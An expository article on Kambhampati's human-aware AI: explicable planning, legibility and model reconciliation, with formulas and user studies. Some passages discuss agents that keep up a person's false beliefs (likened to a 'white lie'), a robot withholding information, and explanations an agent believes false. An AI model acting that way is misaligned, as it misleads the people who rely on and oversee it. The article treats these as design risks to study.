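# Kambhampati's human-aware AI: explicable behaviour and explanation as model reconciliation

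## The presidential address and the mental models it starts from

Human-aware AI is the design of goal-directed AI systems that take people's mental models into account when working with them. A mental model here is a working picture of a task, including the situation, everyone's goals, and what each party's actions require and do. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, needs only its own model when it works alone. When it shares a task with a person, it must also consider the person's goals, abilities, and possibly mistaken beliefs about the agent.

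Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning and decision-making, made human-aware AI the subject of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. The AAAI conference programme lists the talk for the morning of Sunday 4 February 2018, in New Orleans. The written version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2020), appeared in the fall issue of *AI Magazine*. Parts of the argument are much older. His 2016 seminar slides, *Planning Challenges in Human-Machine Collaboration*, reproduce slides from a talk called "Human-Aware AI" that he gave at the University of Washington in November 2007. By 2018 his group also had algorithms for human-aware AI.

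### The case for human-aware AI

Kambhampati complains that AI research has swung between replacing people and augmenting them, and that its best-known successes either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, or competed against them, like Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo Zero in Go and Libratus in poker. Researchers put much less effort into systems that cooperate with people, outside specialities such as tutoring software and social robots. This neglect was already easing when he spoke. The International Joint Conference on AI had made human-aware AI its special theme in 2016, when he chaired its programme, and AAAI opened a special track on human-AI collaboration in 2018.

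He traces part of the neglect to a worry that involving a person is cheating, because the person may end up doing the intelligent part, like the player hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton". Early systems gave some grounds for this worry. Kambhampati's slides for the talk mention planning programs that needed people to manipulate the queue of options the program was searching. He says such systems required humans to be "AI-aware", meaning that people had to make up for what the program could not do.

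Kambhampati replies that more capable systems depend less on people to make up for their limitations, and that cooperation is itself a demanding use of intelligence. Evolutionary accounts hold that humans may have developed their brains less to escape lions than to cooperate and compete with each other. Two people who share a task each build a rough model of the other's goals and abilities, which psychologists call a "theory of mind", and use it to coordinate their work. Psychologists can test children for this ability. In the Sally–Anne test, a child sees one doll hide a marble and leave, sees a second doll move the marble, and then has to say where the first doll will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must keep track of a belief that the child knows to be false.

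The evolutionary story is only an analogy, since an artificial teammate need not do things the human way. In a more directly relevant study from the slides, fifty pairs of people carried out a simulated search-and-rescue task in Minecraft, with one member of each pair playing the robot. Restricting the "robot's" language hurt the team's performance. Pairs with natural language and shared mental models behaved more stably, and operators felt a higher workload when the "robot" was unaware of the challenges they faced. Because a person played the robot, the study is evidence about what a good teammate needs to know, but it doesn't show whether a machine can work that out.

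Kambhampati concludes that designers cannot make an agent human-aware by adding a user interface afterwards, because people's mental models matter in every phase of the agent's cycle of sensing, planning and acting. He acknowledges Barbara Grosz as a predecessor. In her 1994 AAAI presidential address on collaborative systems, she also argued that designers must build collaboration in from the start.

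*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) goes through the cycle in detail. A conventional robot senses physical facts such as whether a door is open, but a robot teammate must also find out what the person intends, knows and needs, by watching or asking, and asking counts as a form of sensing. It has to track the person's beliefs, workload and trust as well as the positions of objects, and predict how its own actions will affect them. Planning includes choosing actions partly for their effect on what the person thinks is happening. Acting includes telling people things, and even the path of a moving arm can change how an onlooker interprets the movement.

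Their example is an imagined rescue team. One robot has a model of what its human partner can lift, so it clears a heavy object from an entrance to let the two of them start exploring. It leaves a medical kit in a hallway where it expects the partner to walk, and tells the partner that the kit is there. Later it borrows equipment from another team but doesn't mention this to the partner, who already has too much to do. So modelling someone's mental state can also lead a robot to say less. An interface added at the end probably couldn't produce any of this behaviour, because the robot uses the person's state to choose its plan.

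### What a planner works with

Kambhampati's group mostly states its ideas in the language of automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) set out the vocabulary in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length account of the group's work.

A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, for instance that the robot is in the hall and that the corridor is clear. Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Driving down a corridor requires the robot to be at the near end and the corridor to be clear. Its effects are that the robot is at the far end and no longer at the near end. In symbols, the agent can carry out action a in state s if pre(a)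 ⊆ s, and the result is the state (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a), where dels(a) is the set of facts the action removes and adds(a) is the set it adds. Every action also has a cost greater than zero.

A planning model M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩ consists of the possible facts F, the available actions A, the initial state I, the goal G and the action costs C. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan costs less in that model.

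A plan is therefore optimal only relative to a model. If someone changes the map or adds a precondition to an action, the same plan may become second-best or impossible. Two parties with different models of the same task can both reason without error and still disagree about which plan is best.

### Whose model, and of whom

The address distinguishes five models. In its notation, R stands for the robot (or any other agent, including pure software) and H for the human. The superscript shows whom a model is about, and a subscript shows who holds it.

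- M^R is the agent's own model: its account of the situation, its goals and what its actions need and do. Left to itself, the agent plans with this alone.
- M^H is the human's own model, which covers the person's goals and what the person is able to do.
- M_r^H is the agent's estimate of M^H. The agent has no direct access to the person's goals and abilities, so it has to plan around this estimate when it wants to help or keep out of the way.
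- M_h^R is the human's model of the agent: what the person believes about the agent's situation, goals and actions.
- The agent's estimate of M_h^R is its best guess at those beliefs. The address marks it with a tilde over the M.

Sreedharan and colleagues caution that a plan that works in M_h^R or M_r^H may fail in the world, because these models are expectations that one party has of the other. M^R and M^H are meant to be executable, so that the agent or the person can carry out a plan that works in them.

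Much of the later notation omits the fifth model. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, uses M_h^R for both the person's beliefs and the robot's estimate of them, because the robot has access only to the estimate. This shorthand hides the risk that an agent with a bad estimate may conform to an expectation the person does not have, or correct a belief the person never held. How serious this risk is depends on where the estimate comes from. Kambhampati notes that in some tasks both parties start with the same model, which the agent can use as its default. In others, the agent has only an incomplete model of the person, or must learn one from past interactions.

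### Proactive help

An agent can use M_r^H to help a person without waiting for a request. In a simulated rescue from the 2016 slides, a commander has to treat casualties in room 1, and their best plan includes fetching a medical kit from room 2. The robot takes a second kit from room 3 and drops it in a hall before the commander passes, so the commander does not have to go to room 2.

If the robot cannot announce its intention, its help has to fit around a plan that the commander will follow regardless. The robot must not disturb anything the commander does before the point of help, and from that point the world must be in the state the commander originally intended. If the rooms are arranged differently, the commander has already collected a kit by the time the robot can step in, so the help is worthless unless the robot can say beforehand what it is going to do.

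Staying out of the way is the other half of proactive help. Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, in *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, treat a case where a robot and a commander have separate tasks and share two medical kits. The robot first lists the goals that the commander might have. As it observes the commander's actions θ, it updates the probability of each goal G by P(G|θ) ∝ P(θ|G), with

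P(θ|G) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is the cost of reaching G without the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it with them. G becomes more probable if the commander's steps so far would be an efficient start towards G but a detour on the way to any other goal. The robot then computes an optimal plan for each candidate goal, weights the plans by likelihood, and calculates the probability that the commander will be using each kit at each moment. They call the resulting curve a resource profile. Finally, an integer program (an optimisation over whole-number choices) finds a plan for the robot whose use of the kits overlaps as little as possible with the commander's.

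Depending on the settings, the robot may choose a less efficient plan to avoid a clash, or wait because the commander is likely to bring a kit closer. Using the profiles, it avoided real conflicts after as few as one to three observations. This approach assumes that people plan roughly optimally for their goals, which is more plausible for a trained commander fetching a kit than for someone pottering about at home.

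Newer work on household robots uses language models for parts of this job. In *ProVox* (2025), a language model proposes the robot's next step from a goal the user has stated, such as packing more snacks into a child's lunchbox. The robot displays and speaks its plan, then waits for the user to confirm it, which takes little effort and protects against a wrong guess. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model simulates the person. The prompt contains the person's schedule and something the robot did without being asked, such as moving a laptop to the sofa when the person was about to put it on the desk, and the model has to predict what the person would do.

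### The blocked path

Helping someone requires an estimate of what that person wants. M_h^R matters for a different problem, which arises when the person watches the agent and tries to make sense of it. In Kambhampati's example, again search and rescue, a human commander directs the operation from outside a damaged building while a robot searches inside for the injured. Both start with the same map. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* describes a setting in which collapsed walls and doors have closed some paths and may have opened others, which the robot discovers as it explores. The robot does not report every change, because constant updates would overload the commander, so M^R and M_h^R come to differ. Here they differ only in the map, but in other cases the robot might have lost a capability or received a new goal without the person knowing.

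Now the robot discovers that rubble blocks the shortest path, which the commander expects it to take. To use invented figures, suppose the expected path costs 3, a detour costs 5, and clearing the rubble costs 4. In M_h^R, which contains no rubble, the expected path is optimal at 3. In M^R, the same path costs 7 because the robot has to clear it first, so the detour is optimal at 5. A commander who sees the robot take the detour cannot tell whether it has made a sensible decision or malfunctioned.

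The robot has two ways to deal with this. It can clear the rubble and take the expected route, although this plan has a cost 2 higher than necessary. This is explicable behaviour, which matches or comes close to what the person expects given M_h^R. Or it can take the detour and tell the commander that the shortest path is blocked. This is model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing M_h^R until the plan makes sense in it. If the rubble is too heavy for the robot to move, only model reconciliation is available.

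## Explicable behaviour: acting as the person expects

Whether the robot should clear the rubble depends on how much the commander's confusion matters compared with the extra work. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, express this comparison as a formula. The agent looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + w · dist(π, π′).

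Here π is a plan that works in M^R, π′ is the plan the person expects given M_h^R, dist measures how different the plans are, and w is the weight of that difference. If w is zero, the agent follows its lowest-cost plan. As w grows, it accepts a higher plan cost to stay close to the expected plan.

Often the person would be content with any of several plans. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore score a plan by its distance from the nearest one:

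E(π, M_h^R) ∝ max over π′ of [−dist(π, π′)].

In the invented figures for the blocked path, clearing the rubble has a cost of 7 and the detour has a cost of 5. Suppose the clearing plan is at distance 0.2 from what the commander expects, because it adds one unexpected action, and the detour is at distance 1. The robot should then clear the rubble if 7 + 0.2w is less than 5 + w, that is, when w is above 2.5.

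Since a plan that works in M_h^R may fail in the world, M_h^R only guides the choice among plans that work in M^R.

### Measuring the distance between plans

Designers can sometimes write down M_h^R, for instance when a factory or household has settled ways of doing a task. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues start from such a model in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016). They assume that people expect the plans that are optimal in M_h^R, and they compare the agent's plan with the nearest of these in three ways.

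- Action distance is 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|, where A and A′ are the sets of actions in the two plans. It ignores the order of the actions.
- Causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact.
- State-sequence distance compares the states that the plans pass through, step by step. If one plan is longer, each of its extra steps counts as a complete mismatch.

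A single distance measure isn't enough. For example, a car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as a car that signals first, so the action distance between them is zero. But the sequence of states differs, and a passenger would notice.

To learn how much each distance matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues asked people to mark each action in a plan as explicable or not, and scored the plan by its share of explicable actions. They then trained a regression model to predict this score from the three distances, and used the predictions to guide a planner. A later action can raise or lower the score. For example, if a car indicates only after it has turned into a parking space and parked, that last action lowers the score of a plan that was fine until then. The planner therefore keeps searching after it finds a first plan, until it has considered all the plans within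 a cost limit.

In a study of a simulated self-driving car, 20 licensed drivers gave 159 assessments of 40 plans. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the majority answers went into M_h^R. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, for example. The best regression model, a random forest, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A linear method accounted for only 54%, so people do not seem to add up the distances in any simple way. In each of 13 new problems, ten test subjects gave the explicable plan a higher score than the lowest-cost plan. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of these problems and the same cost in the other six, where a planner that minimises only cost might still not have picked it.

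The second study used a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, to deliver drinks, parcels and electronic devices. The most efficient plan often put a cup and a device on the same tray, while the explicable plan made separate trips. A random forest trained on 40 labelled samples accounted for 75% of the variation. Nine test subjects judged plans for eight new problems and again gave the explicable plans higher scores.

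It is less clear what these scores measure. A person who objects to coffee next to a laptop may be stating a preference rather than an expectation. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field by members of the same group, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call the experimental design noticeably susceptible to this problem, and say the same of the work by Zhang and colleagues. The distinction may not matter much for a delivery robot, which should keep the coffee away from the laptop either way, but it matters for the theory, which is about what people believe the robot will do.

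### Learning from people's labels

Zhang and colleagues deal with the case where nobody can write M_h^R down. They assume that people understand a plan by assigning its actions to subtasks, such as "collect" or "store", and that an action is inexplicable if the observer can't assign it to any. With N actions in the plan, the score is

(number of actions with at least one label) / N.

The agent learns to predict these labels from examples. It uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items of a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. The agent never builds a planning model of the person's beliefs. It can use the predicted score to choose among finished plans or to guide the search for a new one.

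They first tested this on a simulated rover that had to fill storage areas and observe certain places on a four-by-four grid. The rover also had hidden goals, which made it wander for no visible reason, and a fixed rule supplied the labels in place of people. After 1,000 training examples, the predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. These rough predictions were enough to find plans that scored as more explicable under the rule. In a version that chose plans by how well the observer could guess the next subtask, average plan length rose by at most about 12% in each of six trials.

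The team then tested a real robot that built towers from blocks. People could not tell the heavy blocks from the light ones, so the robot's least-effort plan sometimes seemed to include needless steps. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92. The difference was statistically significant, but the team had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to puzzle people, so the gap would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks.

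One weakness of labels, which Chakraborti and colleagues point out in the survey, is that people can see what an action is for without having expected it. In the rover example that Zhang and colleagues use to explain their method, the rover has just picked up a box. The observer expects it to go and store the box, but it goes to make an observation instead. The observer can label this step "observe", so it counts as explicable even though it was a surprise.

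### Explicable, predictable and legible

Explicability concerns only how closely behaviour matches the person's expectations. Researchers use two related terms for behaviour that people can interpret. Behaviour is *predictable* if few ways of finishing the plan remain once the person knows the goal and has seen the first steps. It is *legible* if it reveals which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing.

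A robot on a tiled floor has to reach a mailbox three tiles east and one tile north, moving one tile at a time. People expect it to take a shortest route, so all four shortest routes are explicable. If the robot goes north first, only one of them remains, so its behaviour is predictable to anyone who knows about the mailbox. If there is also a charger three tiles due north, and the onlooker doesn't know which of the two the robot is heading for, a step north fits both goals. A step east is legible because it rules out the charger, but it leaves three ways to reach the mailbox. If the robot instead wandered in a circle and ended up where only one way forward remained, it would be predictable from there, but the plan as a whole would not be explicable.

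An agent may need all three qualities at once, and *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) shows that they interact. In this account, the observer considers several possible models of the agent, plus a catch-all hypothesis M^0 that none of them is right, perhaps because the agent has broken down. Under M^0, every behaviour is equally likely. Explicability is proportional to the total probability that the observer gives to all models other than M^0 after seeing the behaviour.

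This changes what counts as legible. Earlier methods assumed that the observer knew all of the agent's possible goals, so a strange route could still be legible if it was even stranger for every other goal. The team tested this with pictures of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. They told participants that it might also have other tasks, and they drew a plant and a bin in the office. One route turned so far away from the mail that it should have signalled coffee by the older definition, but 27 of 30 participants answered that the robot was after neither. In another group, which saw a more ordinary route, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. The plant and the bin suggested other tasks to participants, but real offices also contain many such objects.

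In another of their experiments, 22 people rated how surprising they found a roundabout route on two nearly identical maps. They were slightly more surprised on the map with more alternative routes (8.2 against 7.6 on a ten-point scale, p = 0.04). If this small effect is real, distance from the nearest expected plan is not enough to measure explicability, because people also notice how many better options the robot passed up.

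### When the expected plan is too expensive or impossible

All these methods depend on the agent having a feasible plan that is close to what the person expects, and it may not have one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but the robot doesn't fit through the gap. One solution is for the owner to put up barriers, so that customers expect the longer route the robot has to take anyway. The owner only has to put up the barriers once, whereas a robot that conforms by taking less efficient routes has to do so on every trip. Redesigning the environment therefore makes most sense for repetitive work in a fixed place, and isn't an option in a collapsed building.

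Conforming has another drawback, even when the agent can accept a suboptimal plan. If the person's beliefs about the agent are wrong, explicable behaviour confirms them. The commander who sees the robot arrive by the usual route goes on believing the route was clear. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie in their Bayesian account. They suggest a restricted version in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in M^R and picks the one closest to the person's expectations. The agent then never accepts a suboptimal plan to keep up a false impression, but it still doesn't correct the person.

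### Mixing a costlier plan with a shorter explanation

An agent that can communicate doesn't have to choose between conforming completely and explaining everything. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let it do some of each. The agent chooses a plan π together with an explanation ℰ, a set of corrections to M_h^R. The plan must work in M^R, and it must be optimal in M_h^R once the person has accepted the corrections. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the agent picks the one that minimises

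|ℰ| + α × |C(π, M^R) − C\*|.

|ℰ| is the number of corrections, C(π, M^R) is the cost of the plan to the agent, and C\* is the cost of the agent's optimal plan. The weight α says how many corrections the agent would make to avoid one unit of extra cost. A robot with a poor radio link should have a low α, because talking is expensive for it.

If α is zero, the agent ignores cost and chooses the plan that needs the least explaining. Even that plan may require a correction to the person's model. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot, rubble blocked the route that the commander expected. At low α, the robot cleared rubble from another passage to follow a similar route, and reported one blocked path. At high α, it took its lowest-cost route, through gaps left by collapsed walls, and had to make three corrections.

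In a later experiment by the same group, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) showed people three kinds of plan in a mock search-and-rescue game: the robot's optimal plan with a minimal explanation, a balanced plan with a shorter one, and an explicable plan with none. The first two rows of the table give the experiment's averages. The remaining rows use the formula with C\* = 5.5.

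| | Optimal plan | Balanced plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 2.5 | 1 | none |
| Plan cost in M^R | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Value to minimise | 2.5 | 1 + 3α | 10.5α |
| Value at α = 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | **1.05** |
| Value at α = 0.3 | 2.5 | **1.9** | 3.15 |
| Value at α = 1 | **2.5** | 4 | 10.5 |

The explicable plan is best when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan when α is between there and 0.5, and the optimal plan when α is above 0.5. Moving from the optimal to the balanced plan avoids 1.5 corrections but adds 3 units of plan cost. Moving from the balanced to the explicable plan avoids only one more correction and adds another 7.5 units, so it is worthwhile only if the agent gives very little weight to extra work.

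This calculation only illustrates the choice, because the averages come from different maps. They cover 124 cases for the optimal plan, 25 for the balanced plan and 40 for the explicable plan, and only three of the game's 12 maps had both a balanced and an explicable version. A real agent would compare the options on a single map, where the thresholds could be quite different.

Finding the best combination can also be slow, because the planner has to solve a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. In tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, one robot bartender problem with ten differences between M^R and M_h^R took more than an hour and a half.

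The formula also leaves out the person's effort. In the game, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, and it is hard to tell at a glance that no shorter route exists. Some participants asked far more often than others, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the agent learn α separately for each person.

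## Explanation as model reconciliation

Planning programs could explain their plans long before this work, but mostly by justifying each step within their own model. That helps an expert who is debugging the program, but not the commander in the blocked-path example, whose map is out of date. Chakraborti and colleagues, who introduced model reconciliation in 2017, call this older kind of explanation a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener believes.

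The model reconciliation problem starts with a plan π\* that is optimal in M^R and a person whose M_h^R differs from M^R. The agent has to find a set of corrections ℰ such that

C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂), where M̂ = M_h^R + ℰ.

M̂ is the person's model after the corrections, C(π\*, M̂) is the cost of the agent's plan in it, and C\*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in it. If the two costs are equal, the agent's plan is optimal in M̂.

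The method counts corrections by breaking each model into single statements, such as "the corridor is clear at the start" or "driving requires a tucked arm". A correction either adds a statement from M^R to M_h^R or deletes a statement from M_h^R that M^R does not contain, so every correction is true as far as the agent can tell. Without this rule, the method could produce convincing explanations that the agent believes are false.

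### The Fetch robot's extra step

The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its tuck action does both, while its crouch action lowers only the torso. In the example by Chakraborti and colleagues, the robot has to carry a block to another location, so it picks up the block, tucks, drives and puts the block down. The person thinks the robot can drive in any posture, so they regard tucking as a wasted step.

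M^R and M_h^R differ on three points:

- **Arm rule:** driving requires a tucked arm.
- **Torso rule:** driving requires a lowered torso.
- **Tuck effect:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The table covers every combination of corrections and assumes that all actions cost the same. It leaves out picking up the block and putting it down, which are part of every plan.

| Corrections the person accepts | Best plan in the corrected model | Is the robot's plan optimal in it? |
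|---|---|---|
| None | Drive | No |
| Arm rule | Tuck, drive | **Yes** |
| Torso rule | Crouch, drive | No |
| Tuck effect | Drive | No |
| Arm rule and torso rule | Tuck, crouch, drive | No |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | Tuck, drive | **Yes** |
| Torso rule and tuck effect | Tuck (or crouch), drive | **Yes** |
| All three | Tuck, drive | **Yes** |

An explanation is *complete* if it makes the agent's plan optimal in the corrected model. The arm rule alone does this, so it is the *minimally complete* explanation. But if the person later learns the torso rule, they will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the robot's plan will look wrong again.

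A *monotonic* explanation remains complete whatever else the person learns about M^R. Chakraborti and colleagues give the torso rule and the tuck effect together as an example. After hearing this explanation, the person may still believe that crouching would have worked just as well, but no further correction can make the robot's plan look worse than another. The table shows that the arm rule and the tuck effect together would also be a monotonic explanation, so there can be several shortest ones.

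The agent could avoid this analysis by listing every difference between the models. This list is always complete and monotonic, but it may be very long. The agent could instead list only the differences that concern the actions in its plan. In the Fetch example, this shorter list again contains all three corrections. In the blocked-path example, it would leave out the rubble, because the detour doesn't go that way.

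Several minimally complete explanations can also be the same length. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) cites a user study in which people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough measure of how good an explanation is. The search can account for this by penalizing some corrections more than others.

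### Searching over models

The agent finds a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the person's model with A\*, a standard search algorithm. Here, A\* tries the versions with the fewest corrections first.

1. The search begins with M_h^R, without any corrections.
2. A planner computes the cost of the best plan in the current version.
3. If the agent's plan has the same cost in that version, the search stops and returns the corrections made so far.
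4. Otherwise, the search creates a new version for each remaining difference by correcting it, and returns to step 2 with the untested version that has the fewest corrections.

For the Fetch, the search rejects the uncorrected model, then tries single corrections until it reaches the arm rule. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the best plan under the current version of the model.

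The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts with M^R and removes corrections for as long as the plan stays optimal. For the Fetch, it can remove the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both, and never the tuck effect. Once a set of removals makes the plan fail, the search can skip every larger set that includes it. In four test problems with ten differences each, this left between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models to examine.

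Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on three standard planning domains: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), planetary exploration (Rover) and delivering packages (Logistics). No people took part. The researchers created M_h^R by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's own model. The table shows the number of corrections in each kind of explanation for four problems per domain.

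| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Differences in the plan's actions | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Shortest monotonic | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Minimally complete | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |

A minimal explanation is much shorter than the full list of model differences only if most of those differences are irrelevant to the plan. In the Logistics domain, nearly all of them were relevant, so the minimal explanation was not much shorter.

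The bigger problem is time, because each additional difference can double the number of versions the planner has to check. In one BlocksWorld problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, 600 seconds with seven, and 6,850 seconds, or nearly two hours, with ten. An easier problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds. Faster computers help, but the number of versions still grows exponentially.

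The team also tried replacing the full planning step with quicker checks. The checks test whether the agent's plan works in the corrected model, whether its cost has fallen there or the person's expected plan no longer works, and whether each action achieves something a later step needs. In two Logistics problems, this cut the time by almost two thirds but returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five. In BlocksWorld and Rover, the explanations were as short as the exact ones, but the search was hardly any faster.

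### How people explain plans and judge explanations

In the 2018 study with the mock search-and-rescue game, Chakraborti and colleagues first looked at how people explain plans. Participants saw the true map, the robot's plan and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark whatever the teammate needed to know to see that the plan would work and was the best available. Twelve participants explained 12 plans each, and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others did the same task but were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

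So people can produce minimal explanations, but these participants didn't do so unprompted. The researchers suggest that full lists were no burden here, because the maps differed in few places and nobody was short of time.

Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives, which a list of corrections does not do. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching. For example, if the robot has just driven through a corridor marked as blocked, the teammate can tell it is clear.

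In part two, 27 participants took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one overwhelmingly gave the right answer. They also generally recognised when an explanation showed only that the plan would work. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

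The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and narrow. The team recruited participants for part one by emailing students, and nobody in part two was older than 31. The models differed only in the map, which is easy to correct with a mark. The reported accuracy covers people who had asked for an explanation, so it doesn't measure how much the explanation improved their judgement.

### When the agent does not know the person's model

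In the study, the researchers knew what was on the commander's map because they had drawn it. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists such access to the person's model as one of three usual assumptions of model reconciliation. The other two are that the agent's model is correct and that both models are deterministic, meaning that they involve no chance.

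If the agent knows which of the human's beliefs it is unsure about, it can look for an explanation that works in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that is uncertain about four of a commander's beliefs, including whether the commander knows that the robot can't use its hands. Four yes-or-no uncertainties give 16 possible models, but the robot only needs to check two: the most restrictive, in which every uncertain obstacle is real, and the most permissive, in which none is. If the plan works in the most restrictive model, it works in all 16. If there is no better plan in the most permissive model, there is none in any of the others.

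The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know. In this example, the robot explains that clearing rubble takes a working hand, which the commander knew. The robot can avoid this by asking first. If the commander already knows that a certain path has collapsed, the robot's plan may need no explanation.

A question from the person can also narrow what the agent has to explain. If the person asks "why not the shortest path?", the explanation only has to show that the agent's plan is at least as good as that alternative. The agent can then use a rough guess about M_h^R, for instance that it is M^R with some facts missing, and add back just enough facts to show why the alternative fails. The guess can even be an empty model, since a person who knows of no obstacles would think that any plan could work.

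An AI system can also learn from people's reactions which facts resolve their confusion. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a warehouse robot that confuses a new employee by sometimes leaving its delivery route to visit a docking station. Saying that the station charges the battery won't help if the employee believes the battery is full, so the robot can't rely on explaining the detour alone.

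In this method, people read a few facts about the robot, watch it take a step and say whether the step makes sense. From these answers, the system learns to predict how each set of facts will change people's judgements. It then picks the set that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step understandable. The method requires a group of people whose beliefs resemble the eventual user's, which is plausible for new warehouse staff but less so for the general public.

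The most recent approach infers the disagreement from the person's question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) develops it for a wheelchair with a robot arm that helps people with motor impairments with everyday tasks. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model picks out the object and the action and looks for them in the robot's records of known objects, objects in view and available actions. The explanation depends on where the search fails. The robot may have no record of this kind of object, may not have detected the cup, or may lack the skill, or its records may show an unmet precondition.

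The system also drops the assumption that the robot is right. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the system updates the robot's model.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each in simulation. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the unmet preconditions. Some of the mistakes came from obscure labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the 79% to 92%. A vision-language model that was given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse.

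These figures measure whether the explanations were correct, and no user study has yet tested whether they help people. The system explains why a single action is unavailable but does not justify whole plans. Unlike an agent with an estimate of M_h^R, it can't predict that a plan will cause confusion, because it learns about a disagreement only when the user asks.

### When the person cannot check the plan

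The method assumes that people plan optimally, and better knowledge of M_h^R doesn't remove this assumption. A complete explanation guarantees that no better plan exists in the corrected model, but the person still has to work this out. This can be hard, which may be why participants in the game sometimes queried even explicable plans.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem, splitting it into parts, or showing the person a worse alternative. One example may be easier to grasp than a proof, though it doesn't show that every other alternative is worse. They concede that these remedies mostly come from techniques for reducing a computer's workload, and that nobody can yet model human reasoning well enough to predict how hard an explanation will be to follow.

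### Questioning a plan by adding constraints

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, object to both assumptions. An agent may not know the person's model, and for problems with time and numerical quantities, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case. They propose that people explore a plan by asking for changes to it. The system turns each question into a constraint, solves the problem again and shows the new plan next to the old one. The person can then ask another question or stop.

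In the blocked-path example, the commander might ask why the robot took the detour. The system would forbid the detour and return a plan in which the robot clears the rubble, at a cost of 7 instead of the detour's 5. The commander would learn about the rubble and the extra cost without the robot having to estimate anyone's beliefs.

This approach fits the way people question plans. When Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three domains, about 90% of their 168 questions asked why the plan contained one thing rather than another. The approach is also fairly quick, with a median increase in planning time of under four seconds for every problem tested. However, the planner only had to find a workable plan, and in 86 of 840 cases it failed to do so within the time limit. Sometimes the constrained plan was better than the original, a possibility that model reconciliation rules out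 by assuming the agent's plan is the best one.

There is less evidence that it helps people understand plans. In a study with 20 volunteers, everyone could ask questions and see alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. That half gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the others. The study tested highlighting and did not compare constraints with corrections. Some participants still wanted to know the rules behind the plan, which model reconciliation would provide.

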